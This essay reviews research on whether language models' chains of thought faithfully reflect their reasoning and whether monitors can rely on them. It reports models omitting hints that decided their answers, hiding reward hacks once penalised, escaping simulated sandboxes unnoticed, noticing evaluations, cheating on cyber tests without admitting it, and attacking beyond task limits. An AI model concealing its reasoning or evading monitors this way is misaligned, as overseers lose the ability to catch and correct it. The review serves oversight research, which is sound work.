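An experimenter can test whether a model needs its chain of thought by removing it and seeing whether accuracy falls. Testing whether the chain reports what influenced the answer requires changing something that might influence the answer, then checking whether the chain mentions it. The experiment by Vankov and colleagues, in which a model did nearly as well without its chain on most tasks, tested only whether the model needed the chain.

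Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show customers the actual chains of their main models. Customers therefore can't read the chain, even if it is perfectly faithful. They may see a summary instead, which could leave out or tidy up what the model wrote.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation with its internal computation. They broke the network's activity into features, patterns that tend to stand for something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6". They then traced which features influenced which others, and checked some of these links by suppressing features and seeing what changed.

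When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the total was in the low nineties, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, but they found no sign of carrying. The model had presumably learned to add by getting sums right in training, and learned to describe addition from people's explanations.

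This closely resembles what Wason and Evans found, because the explanation came after the answer and described a respectable method that hadn't produced it. But because the explanation came afterward, it isn't direct evidence about chains of thought, which are written before the answer. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, those words would have been part of the input to later passes, which could have used them.

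Another of the study's examples does involve a chain of thought. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. It wrote down a value, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the 4 to choose that value.

The written cosine in this example would probably have passed one of the tests for openness, which checks whether a written step affects the answer. If an experimenter had replaced the cosine with another number, the model would probably have multiplied that number by 5 and given a different answer. But the user's remark had determined the cosine, even though the chain presented it as a calculation. The experimenter would have had to change the remark to find the real cause. The study examined only a few cases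 in detail, and its method captures only part of what a network computes, so it shows that such backward reasoning happens but not how often.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

Hint experiments measure how often a chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer. As in the stockings experiment, researchers introduce an influence, measure its effect and look for it in the explanation.

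Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. Their prompts included several solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). On 13 kinds of reasoning problem, this and a similar trick lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, because the models picked the answer that the prompt suggested. The models gave other reasons in their chains of thought. The researchers read 426 chains that supported such an answer and found only one that mentioned the influence.

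These models had not learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so reasoning models might have given more accurate accounts of how they reached their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint, and counted how many did.

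A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, so they had to correct for switches that the hint didn't cause. Let *p* be the rate at which answers move to the hinted option, *q* the rate at which they move to some other option, and *n* the number of options. If random changes spread evenly, the share of switches due to the hint is about

1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2)*p*)

Suppose that adding a hint to four-option questions makes 20 percent of answers switch to the hinted option, while 4 percent switch to the other two combined. The other two average 2 percent each, so about 2 percent of answers would have switched to the hinted option by chance. The hint therefore caused about nine-tenths of the switches to that option.

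After this correction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent. Claude's chains averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left out the hint and about 1,440 when they mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. But the results show that even a long, detailed chain can leave out what settled the answer.

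A model can use these hints without any working, though. "The professor favours C" can influence the answer in a single forward pass and leave no trace in the text. In August 2025 the evaluation organisation METR repeated the experiment with clues that a model had to decode in several steps. When models couldn't decode a clue without writing, their chains of thought nearly always showed that they were using it. This is what we would expect from the serial-computation account. The openness claim therefore seems to hold better for the parts of a problem that a model has to work out than for influences that can affect the answer without any working. In the example of the two suppliers, a reader could trust the arithmetic more than the stated reason for the choice.

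### Solving one maze with the search for another

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling a model's written steps thinking. They think the word misleads users about how far to trust an answer and misleads researchers about what to study. They ask whether the question and the written steps together lead logically to the solution, or merely make the right next tokens more probable. They leave aside whether models reason like people, which they consider hard to pin down.

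Nobody can easily check this for a model like R1, which may write pages of ordinary English about a small problem. Their strongest evidence therefore comes from *Beyond Semantics*, whose experiments used small models and a task where a program can check every step. The task was to find a route through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. A standard search algorithm called A* solved each maze and recorded its work. At every stage, A* looks next at the square *n* with the lowest value of

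*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the number of moves from the start to that square and *h* is the distance from there to the goal, counted along rows and columns as if there were no walls. The record lists each square that the search considers or finishes with, along with its *g* and *h*.

The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some networks learned from each maze with its own search record and solution. For others, they shuffled the records, so each maze came with the record of a search through an unrelated maze but kept its own correct solution. The table shows the percentage of new mazes that each network solved.

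| Training text | Mazes without loops | Mazes with loops | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each maze's own search** | 79.9 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| **Another maze's search** | 83.3 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The first column shows networks trained on mazes without loops, and the other two show networks trained on mazes with loops. None trained on caves, which are open spaces carved out by a random walk. A network trained on loop-free mazes with solutions alone solved only 10 percent of such mazes, so writing a search before the answer helped a great deal, even when the search had nothing to do with the maze. The checker found no valid search in any correct answer from the networks trained on shuffled records.

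Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes didn't restore the connection between the written search and the answer. It raised the accuracy of the network trained on mazes with loops and matching searches from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of that network's correct answers that came with a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. For the network trained on loop-free mazes, that share stayed at about 98 percent.

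This is convincing evidence that written steps can help without meaning what they appear to mean. They give the network extra passes in which to compute, as the filler characters did in the study by Jang and colleagues. The result is weaker evidence about how networks use steps that do fit the problem. A network trained on shuffled records gains nothing from their contents, which never include anything useful about the maze, but a network trained on matching records could rely heavily on theirs.

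One result suggests that the networks do use the content of the records. When only some of the records in a smaller training set came from other mazes, accuracy dropped, and it recovered as the set approached full shuffling. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. But if the networks had never used the content, it is hard to see why making some records unreliable should have lowered accuracy so much. A mixture would harm a network that had learned to use the records, because it couldn't distinguish the reliable ones from the rest.

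*Beyond Semantics* also sets a very strict standard when it says that if validity were a reliable guide, every correct route would come with a valid search. A single illegal step among thousands of tokens makes the whole search invalid. For loop-free mazes like those in training, 97.7 percent of correct routes came with a flawless search. In a separate experiment on mazes harder than those in training, the figure was 51.8 percent. This lower figure is a better reason for doubt, because users most need an explanation when a problem is unusual.

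Kambhampati and colleagues also cite work with larger models that had already learned ordinary language. In that work, models trained on incorrect intermediate steps and correct final answers did better at answering questions than models trained on correct steps. In another study, R1's long, meandering chains were the best for training a smaller model, but people rated them the hardest to interpret. In experiments with users, people who saw a chain or a summary were more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Mercier and Sperber would expect this, because reasons persuade people even when they don't explain anything.

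Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about the word "aha" is less convincing. DeepSeek had described it as a striking development when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a solution, as if it had suddenly realised something. They reply that a person's "aha" marks a change of internal state, whereas the model's next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token to read. But something in the pass that produced "aha" made that word likely. The network may have detected a mistake in the text, or copied a phrase that often appears at that point in worked solutions. The absence of a lasting inner state doesn't show which of these happened, and only an experiment can.

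As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the chain as an addition to the prompt. If *T* is the task and *A* the added text, training finds additions for which

P(the model solves *T* given *T* + *A*) > P(the model solves *T* given *T* alone)

*A* doesn't have to make sense to a reader to satisfy this formula, but it can, because correct working would also raise the probability of a correct answer. The formula doesn't show how much of a real model's chain consists of working and how much is text that helps for some other reason.

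### What an unreliable chain can still reveal

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking solutions directly instead of using the chain of thought to decide whether to trust them. That is good advice for mazes and proofs, which a program can check. It is less helpful for choosing a supplier or diagnosing an illness, where there may be no way to verify the answer in time.

A chain can also be informative without being reliably faithful. Suppose that a model relies on a planted hint in 20 percent of its answers. It mentions the hint in 25 percent of those cases, and in 1 percent of the cases where the hint made no difference. If a chain mentions the hint, the probability that the model relied on it is

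(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 0.86

If the chain doesn't mention anything improper, the probability that something improper happened falls only from 20 to about 16 percent. The lack of a mention is therefore almost no evidence, although a mention is strong evidence. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against treating a clean chain as proof that nothing improper happened. Readers can follow up on admissions without making that mistake.

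They partly accept this. They allow that some passages may correspond to real reasoning but deny that users can count on it, and they expect the correspondence to weaken as developers train models more heavily on final answers. They also exempt from their criticism research into how the tokens help the model itself, as opposed to what a user can learn from them.

### Arguments within a chain

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, take a much more favourable view of what models write. They start from Mercier and Sperber's idea that people reason best when they argue with others. They propose that reasoning models do well because their chains simulate such an argument, with different perspectives that question and correct one another. They leave open whether a chain simulates a group or a single mind imagining one.

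The study compared answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, with answers from ordinary models that share their origins. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify signs of conversation in the text. After adjustment for length, R1's chains were 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a switch in perspective. The gaps between QwQ and its counterpart were larger. R1 also showed more of this behaviour on harder problems.

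Gemini then divided the chains into voices and gave each a personality. When R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven voices. One proposed new wordings, and another objected that "deep-seated" added an idea that wasn't in the original. To test this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number, and when there were two speakers it assigned 82 percent of the words correctly. However, every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show that Gemini would recognise one person thinking aloud as a single speaker, since that person might also say "but that can't be right".

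Kambhampati and colleagues criticise the study by Kim and colleagues for not connecting what the chain appears to describe with the final result. The objection is fair for counting voices, but Kim and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on number puzzles like the Game of 24, but with different targets. They rewarded correct answers and, to a small extent, format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and questions and disagreements became more common although nothing rewarded them directly.

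Before reinforcement learning, they also trained some models on dialogues between several characters and others on solutions in a single voice. Both sets of training examples covered the same problems and had correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen models were right 38 percent of the time if they had started with dialogues and 28 percent if they had started with monologues. For a small Llama model after 150 steps, the figures were 40 and 18 percent. Conversation may help in itself, but the dialogues may also have included more checking and more changes of plan, which a single voice could do just as well. A Qwen model without either kind of initial training eventually caught up with the one that had started with dialogues.

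Kim and colleagues found a feature inside an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 that is active on words like "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise in conversation. Strengthening it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles doubled accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. With the feature strengthened, the chains of thought also contained more questions, disagreement and checking of results. So a signal associated with exclamations of surprise can be involved in solving a problem, which makes it harder to dismiss every "aha" as imitation.

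It is less clear that conversation made the difference. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something more specific to the surprise feature, perhaps a tendency to doubt the previous step. Kim and colleagues estimated that four strategies they could count in the text, such as checking and backtracking, accounted for 0.066 of the total effect of 0.294, or a little over a fifth. The rest might have come through the arguments between perspectives, or through changes in the computation that never appeared in the text.

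Strengthening a feature changes both the text and the hidden computation, so it can't separate their effects. An experimenter could instead leave the network unchanged and edit the text it has written. Suppose a model writes an equation, notes that it uses the same number twice, and tries another. The experimenter could replace the objection and the new attempt with a neutral remark of the same length, then let the model continue. If the model then usually settles for the faulty equation, the written objection helped produce the correction. If it finds the mistake just as often, the objection only reported, or imitated, a correction that the network could make anyway.

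## Does the analogy support monitoring a model's reasoning?

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which run programs, browse the web and change files over many steps with nobody watching. One safeguard is a monitor, usually a second language model, that reads the agent's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. A person or a program can then block the agent's action or investigate.

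Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should study this safeguard and take care not to destroy it by accident. The authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The argument for monitoring has four premises:

1. The most dangerous acts need extended reasoning.
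2. Extended reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought.
3. The chain of thought reveals enough for a reader to detect harmful intent.
4. All of this will stay true as developers change how they train models.

If these hold, a monitor that reads chains of thought can catch the most dangerous acts.

Korbak and colleagues borrow the term "working memory" but otherwise argue from how the models work. Their argument will be easy to accept for anyone who thinks of a chain of thought as System 2. People may steal something small on impulse, but they plan a bank robbery. On this view, a model would also plan a serious harmful act, and somebody could read the plan if the model wrote it out.

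Korbak and colleagues distinguish between needing to reason in text and merely tending to. In the example of the two suppliers, the model needed to write out the arithmetic, but only habit could have made it write that it was favouring the manager's choice. Monitoring is more dependable where the model needs the text, because the model would fail at the task without writing it, whereas it could lose a habit and remain just as capable. Nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from need rather than habit.

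### Do the most dangerous acts need long reasoning?

Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks require deliberate reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. They point out that models in 2025 probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack even without safeguards, and they expect that models able to do so will rely on sophisticated planning. That is plausible, but the evidence shows only that such attacks are difficult. The models may have lacked knowledge or skill, and a skilled attacker can do quickly what a beginner has to work out. The paper leaves open whether a more skilled model would still need to reason through an attack.

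De Neys's evidence counts against exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain responses, wherever people have had enough practice. The analogy therefore doesn't establish that a model must deliberate to produce a complicated plan. It suggests that training will move some tasks from slow reasoning to immediate answers.

This has happened with mathematics. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one experiment, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more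 than about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated a time horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is loose because Astra solved nearly all of them. The same researchers' median forecast, from data up to April 2026, had been that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028. These figures measure how hard a problem is for people, not how many dependent steps the network takes, but they show that developers can't assume a task needs written reasoning because a person would need half an hour to think it through.

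Some harmful acts need almost no reasoning. An agent with access to a company's bank account can send money to the wrong person in one step. The damage depends on the access people have given the agent. Korbak and colleagues expect more such cases as people trust AI with more important work.

A defender of monitoring can reply that the worst plans would take a student far more than 40 minutes. Another AISI experiment offers some support for this reply. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. In the weakest sandbox, though, 45 percent of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm. That version had its safeguards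 switched off, and the figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try.

The premise is therefore reasonable for long and complicated plans, but how long and complicated they must be depends on the model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a requirement for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Before basing one on reading chains of thought, developers would have to test what dangerous things a model can do without its chain, and establish that single forward passes aren't enough to cause a catastrophe.

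### Does long reasoning have to pass through the text?

Human deliberation needs working memory, so the analogy rightly suggests that long reasoning needs somewhere to keep intermediate results. But the analogy gives no reason to think that an observer could read those results, because human working memory is private.

That reason comes from the design of the transformer. As in the swapped-cups example, a transformer can send a result from a late layer back to the first only by writing it as a token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. They add that people can understand this text by default, because models learn from human writing to use words in the ordinary way. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the text is readable, however, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with meanings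 of its own.

The wiring also guarantees less text than one might expect. Suppose that a plan needs *S* steps that depend on one another, and that one forward pass can carry out at most *L* of them. A model that writes *k* tokens before its final pass can complete at most (*k* + 1)*L* steps, so it needs

*k* ≥ *S*/*L* − 1

If a plan takes 6,000 steps and the model can do 60 per pass, the model must write at least 99 tokens. If it writes 5,000, the other 4,901 may contribute nothing to the plan. Doubling the number of steps per pass lowers the minimum to 49. A monitor can therefore be sure that the text contains some of the plan's intermediate results, but not that it contains the most incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues accept this and say that a chain of thought might contain only harmless-looking reasoning even on a hard task.

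Intermediate results can also be stored outside the chain of thought. An agent reads back its own commands and their output, so it can keep track of a plan through a series of files and search results. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes OpenAI's tests of Astra, in which some successful simulated attacks consisted entirely of commands to tools, with no reasoning tokens even at the highest reasoning settings.

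A monitor can also read commands, so these attacks were visible, but a command to copy a folder looks the same whether the agent is backing it up or stealing its contents. The premise is true if "the chain of thought" means all the text that the agent reads back. If it means only the reasoning, the premise is false for some of the acts that are most important to catch.

### Can a reader detect intent from the text?

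Chains of thought have often been surprisingly explicit. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving, and one that wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. These examples show that a chain of thought can reveal misbehavior, but not how often a monitor would miss it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour that matter to the people overseeing it. It uses 13 evaluations of three kinds, in 24 environments, to measure this.

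| Kind of test | What the experimenters set up | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention** | They change something, for example by adding a hint | Why the model's behaviour changed |
| **Process** | They choose a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as one that requires a certain theorem | Which steps the model took |
| **Outcome** | They choose a task where they can check the result for a property such as cheating | Whether the result has that property |

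The score has to count both missed cases and false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything never misses a cheat. OpenAI used a measure called G-mean², which is

(share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but clears no honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 90 percent of cheating runs and clears 80 percent of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

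In OpenAI's experiments, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only the actions and answers. They also did better when the agent reasoned for longer. In Anthropic's hint experiments, Claude's chains were longer when they left out the hint. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic compared individual chains, while OpenAI compared levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning can give a monitor more evidence on average, even if the length of a particular chain doesn't indicate whether it is honest.

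Monitorability was very low on the Scruples task, which tests whether a model's chain of thought reveals that it is adjusting its answer to please the user. A model can make that adjustment without writing out any reasoning, so OpenAI's results fit the distinction between reasoning a model needs to write out and reasoning it only tends to write out. The average across all the tests obscures this difference.

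*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a method that requires fewer resources. A language model scores each chain for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer). The leading models scored well. But a model that has memorized that the ball costs 5 cents and writes out the algebra anyway would also score well on both measures, even though its chain wouldn't show where the answer came from.

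In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to relying on the chain of thought in this way. They argue that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. A convincing chain can leave out what determined the answer, and researchers can study a network directly, as they did when Claude added 36 and 59. About a quarter of the papers that Barez and colleagues surveyed treated the chain as a way of interpreting the model.

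METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replies that complete faithfulness is a very high bar, and that most safety work may not need it. It suggests treating the chain as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint, since an incomplete account can still be accurate in what it includes.

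These replies work for catching misbehaviour, because an admission in a chain of thought is strong evidence even if many chains leave things out. Yoshua Bengio, who in 2019 called System 2 the future of deep learning, co-wrote both the Korbak and Barez papers. The two are compatible, because the first recommends the chain as one source of warnings and the second denies that it is an explanation.

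The objection still applies when someone uses a clean chain of thought to declare a model safe. In July 2026, AISI gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or attacking systems unrelated to the task. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their chains of thought. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

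Monitors also have to catch harm that involves no bad intent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things monitoring should detect. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because it misread a name, its chain of thought may describe an honest plan. A monitor would then have to notice the error rather than signs of deceit, which may require it to understand the task as well as the agent does.

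### Will training leave the text readable?

Every training run changes the probabilities of the tokens in a model's chain of thought, and developers can change what they reward. This makes a chain of thought less permanent than System 2 in the popular picture, where it is a permanent part of the mind that thinks in roughly the same way throughout life.

The best reason to expect readable chains is that developers usually reward only the final result. OpenAI compares the chain to a private space where the model isn't punished for what it writes. By contrast, when a chatbot is told to think step by step, its reasoning has to look as helpful and harmless as the rest of its reply. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found that it rose early on and then changed little. This evidence comes from only two runs, and OpenAI didn't rule out a decline with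 much more training.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the chain did affect the reward, because a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that the developers didn't intend, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent, and the share of hacks never mentioned in the chain rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

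According to a passage from Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features associated with hacking also became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacks that the chain mentions** | 89 | 80 |
| **Hacks that the chain doesn't mention** | 11 | 46 |
| **All hacks** | 100 | 126 |

A developer who judged the problem by how often the reasoning mentioned hacking would have thought it had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a similar run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the mechanism probably does.

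Suppose the reward is

*R* = *r* − *λm*

where *r* is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, *m* is 1 if the chain mentions a hack, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. Let honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time and hacks always pass. With *λ* at 0.5, honest work earns 0.6 on average, a hack that the chain mentions earns 0.5, and a silent hack earns 1. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because a silent hack never pays it. The penalty would favour honest work only if the model couldn't hack without writing about it, and even then the model might learn to use more innocent words.

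Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Thinking of the chain as System 2 would have been misleading here, because if the chain were the model's deliberation, punishing bad deliberation should make the model deliberate better.

Leaving the chain out of the reward doesn't remove all pressure on it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters produce the chain and the answer, so training the answer to look good may affect the chain too. A penalty for length could make a model skip steps that would have been useful to a monitor. Developers who showed customers full chains might come under pressure to make the chains look safe, which is why the paper makes no recommendation about showing them.

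New designs also threaten monitoring. A network that feeds vectors back into itself, as Coconut does, or runs its layers several times for each token, can carry out more steps before it has to write. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that some changes of architecture improve reasoning without a chain. So does lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training. This second finding is more awkward because developers want better prediction anyway. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they grow more intelligent.

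Pachocki and colleagues also looked at how well models can control what they write in their chains of thought, for example by avoiding a certain word when told to. A model that can leave out a word on request might also be able to leave out a plan. In March 2026 The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study in which hardly any model could follow such instructions reliably. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", used the word, noted the mistake and then used it four more times. By September, according to Financial Express, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 percent of chains of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

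The causes are still unclear. The March study found that reinforcement learning on checkable problems made models much worse at controlling their chains of thought, while Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, and training on text from other models, can make them better at it. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on the tasks and on how much training came before. Nobody can yet predict from a description of a training run whether it will make the chain easier or harder to monitor.

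Experts already disagreed before Astra about whether reasoning would move out of the text, as Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 interviews in May. The researchers expected monitoring to get worse where it depends on the model's need to write out its reasoning. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

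Monitoring still works, however. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in its chain of thought. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from Google's report that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that concealing it makes the model worse at hard tasks. We would expect this if the model still needs the text for hard tasks. AISI also thinks monitoring remains useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

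Developers could slow the decline in monitorability, with some trade-offs. OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor because more of its work was in the text. OpenAI calls the extra computation, or the slight loss of ability, a monitorability tax. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers could also return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training, or decide against a new architecture.

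Whether developers will make the sacrifices needed to keep chains of thought readable depends partly on their competitors. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned of a race towards models whose reasoning can't be monitored. He had signed the paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers report this information to the EU's AI Office. Regulators would at least learn from these reports when a safeguard is failing, but reporting doesn't oblige anyone to keep it working. So the premise that chains will stay readable is a poor forecast, though keeping them readable is still a reasonable aim.

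### The argument without System 2

None of the evidence for these premises comes from the similarity between a chain of thought and human deliberation, and one can make the whole argument without mentioning that similarity.

| With the analogy | Without it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous acts need deliberation | Tests identify harmful tasks that this model fails when it can't write |
| Deliberation takes place in the chain of thought | On those tasks, intermediate results must pass through text, including commands |
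| The chain reveals what the model intends | Monitors caught a known share of misbehaviour in comparable tests |
| Reasoning models think in words | Developers repeat the tests whenever they change the training or the architecture |

The conclusion in the right-hand column is more modest and covers only the harmful tasks for which a model still needs to reason in text. A monitor should catch roughly the same share of these as it caught in the tests, provided that the tests resemble real use.

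The difference matters when models improve. Let *n* be the share of harmful acts that need written reasoning, *d* the share of those that a monitor catches, and *e* the share it catches of the rest. Altogether it catches

*nd* + (1 − *n*)*e*

Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of harmful acts that need writing (*d*) and 30 percent of those that don't (*e*). If 80 percent of harmful acts need writing (*n*), it catches 78 percent overall. If better models bring *n* down to 40 percent, it catches only 54 percent, even though *d* and *e* haven't changed. Someone who relies on the analogy has no reason to expect this drop, because planning a theft looks like deliberation whether or not the model has to write the plan down.

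The restated argument is also less vulnerable to disputes in psychology. If Melnikoff and Bargh are right that dividing thinking into two types is a mistake, that undermines the argument based on System 2 but not the restated one, which is about layers and tokens. The restated argument's weaknesses are practical. Tests may not resemble real use, especially as models increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of the runs in one pre-release test. OpenAI adds that as models misbehave less often in tests, experimenters have fewer cases for measuring how well a monitor works.

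### What the analogy gets wrong and what it adds

A model's fast replies can do harm by carrying out a harmful instruction or favouring the wrong supplier, and the attacks without any reasoning tokens were not mere reflexes. A company that takes the analogy to mean that System 1 only reacts and System 2 does the scheming might monitor the model's reasoning mode and leave its fast mode alone. Help Net Security notes that models determine how much reasoning to write for each action. A short chain therefore doesn't show that an action is trivial.

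A chain of thought may mention an act only as a possibility, so the reader has to distinguish suppositions from decisions rather than treat the chain as a confession. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Argon wrote that hijacking a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form that a computer can run) would make Argon a famous example of a deceptive AI, and that it must not do that. A monitor that reacted to the word "hijack" would have raised the alarm even though Argon had decided against the hijacking.

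The popular account also presents System 2 as a restraint on bad impulses, which may lead people to trust a model more when it has considered whether an action is allowed. In AISI's tests, models that reasoned about whether something counted as cheating sometimes cheated anyway. In separate simulated cybersecurity tests, which Financial Express also describes, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, often after acknowledging the limits of the task in its reasoning. In those cases, the reasoning was useful to a monitor because it showed that Astra had registered the limits, but it didn't stop the attack. Telling Astra explicitly that anything not listed as allowed was forbidden made the attacks much less common.

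Psychology's long experience with people's explanations of themselves is more useful here than the picture of two systems. Wason and Evans showed that people's stated reasons were unreliable by changing the rule on the cards, not by reading the reasons more closely. OpenAI's intervention tests follow the same principle.

That experience also suggests treating a model's account of its behaviour with more suspicion than its working. When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new answers and chains of thought. This improved monitoring, especially where the model had reasoned little the first time, but the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the answers. The new chains came after the original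 decision, so they could contain invented reasons like those of Wason's participants. But OpenAI checked the monitors' verdicts against what it knew about each run, so the extra text helped them even if parts were made up.
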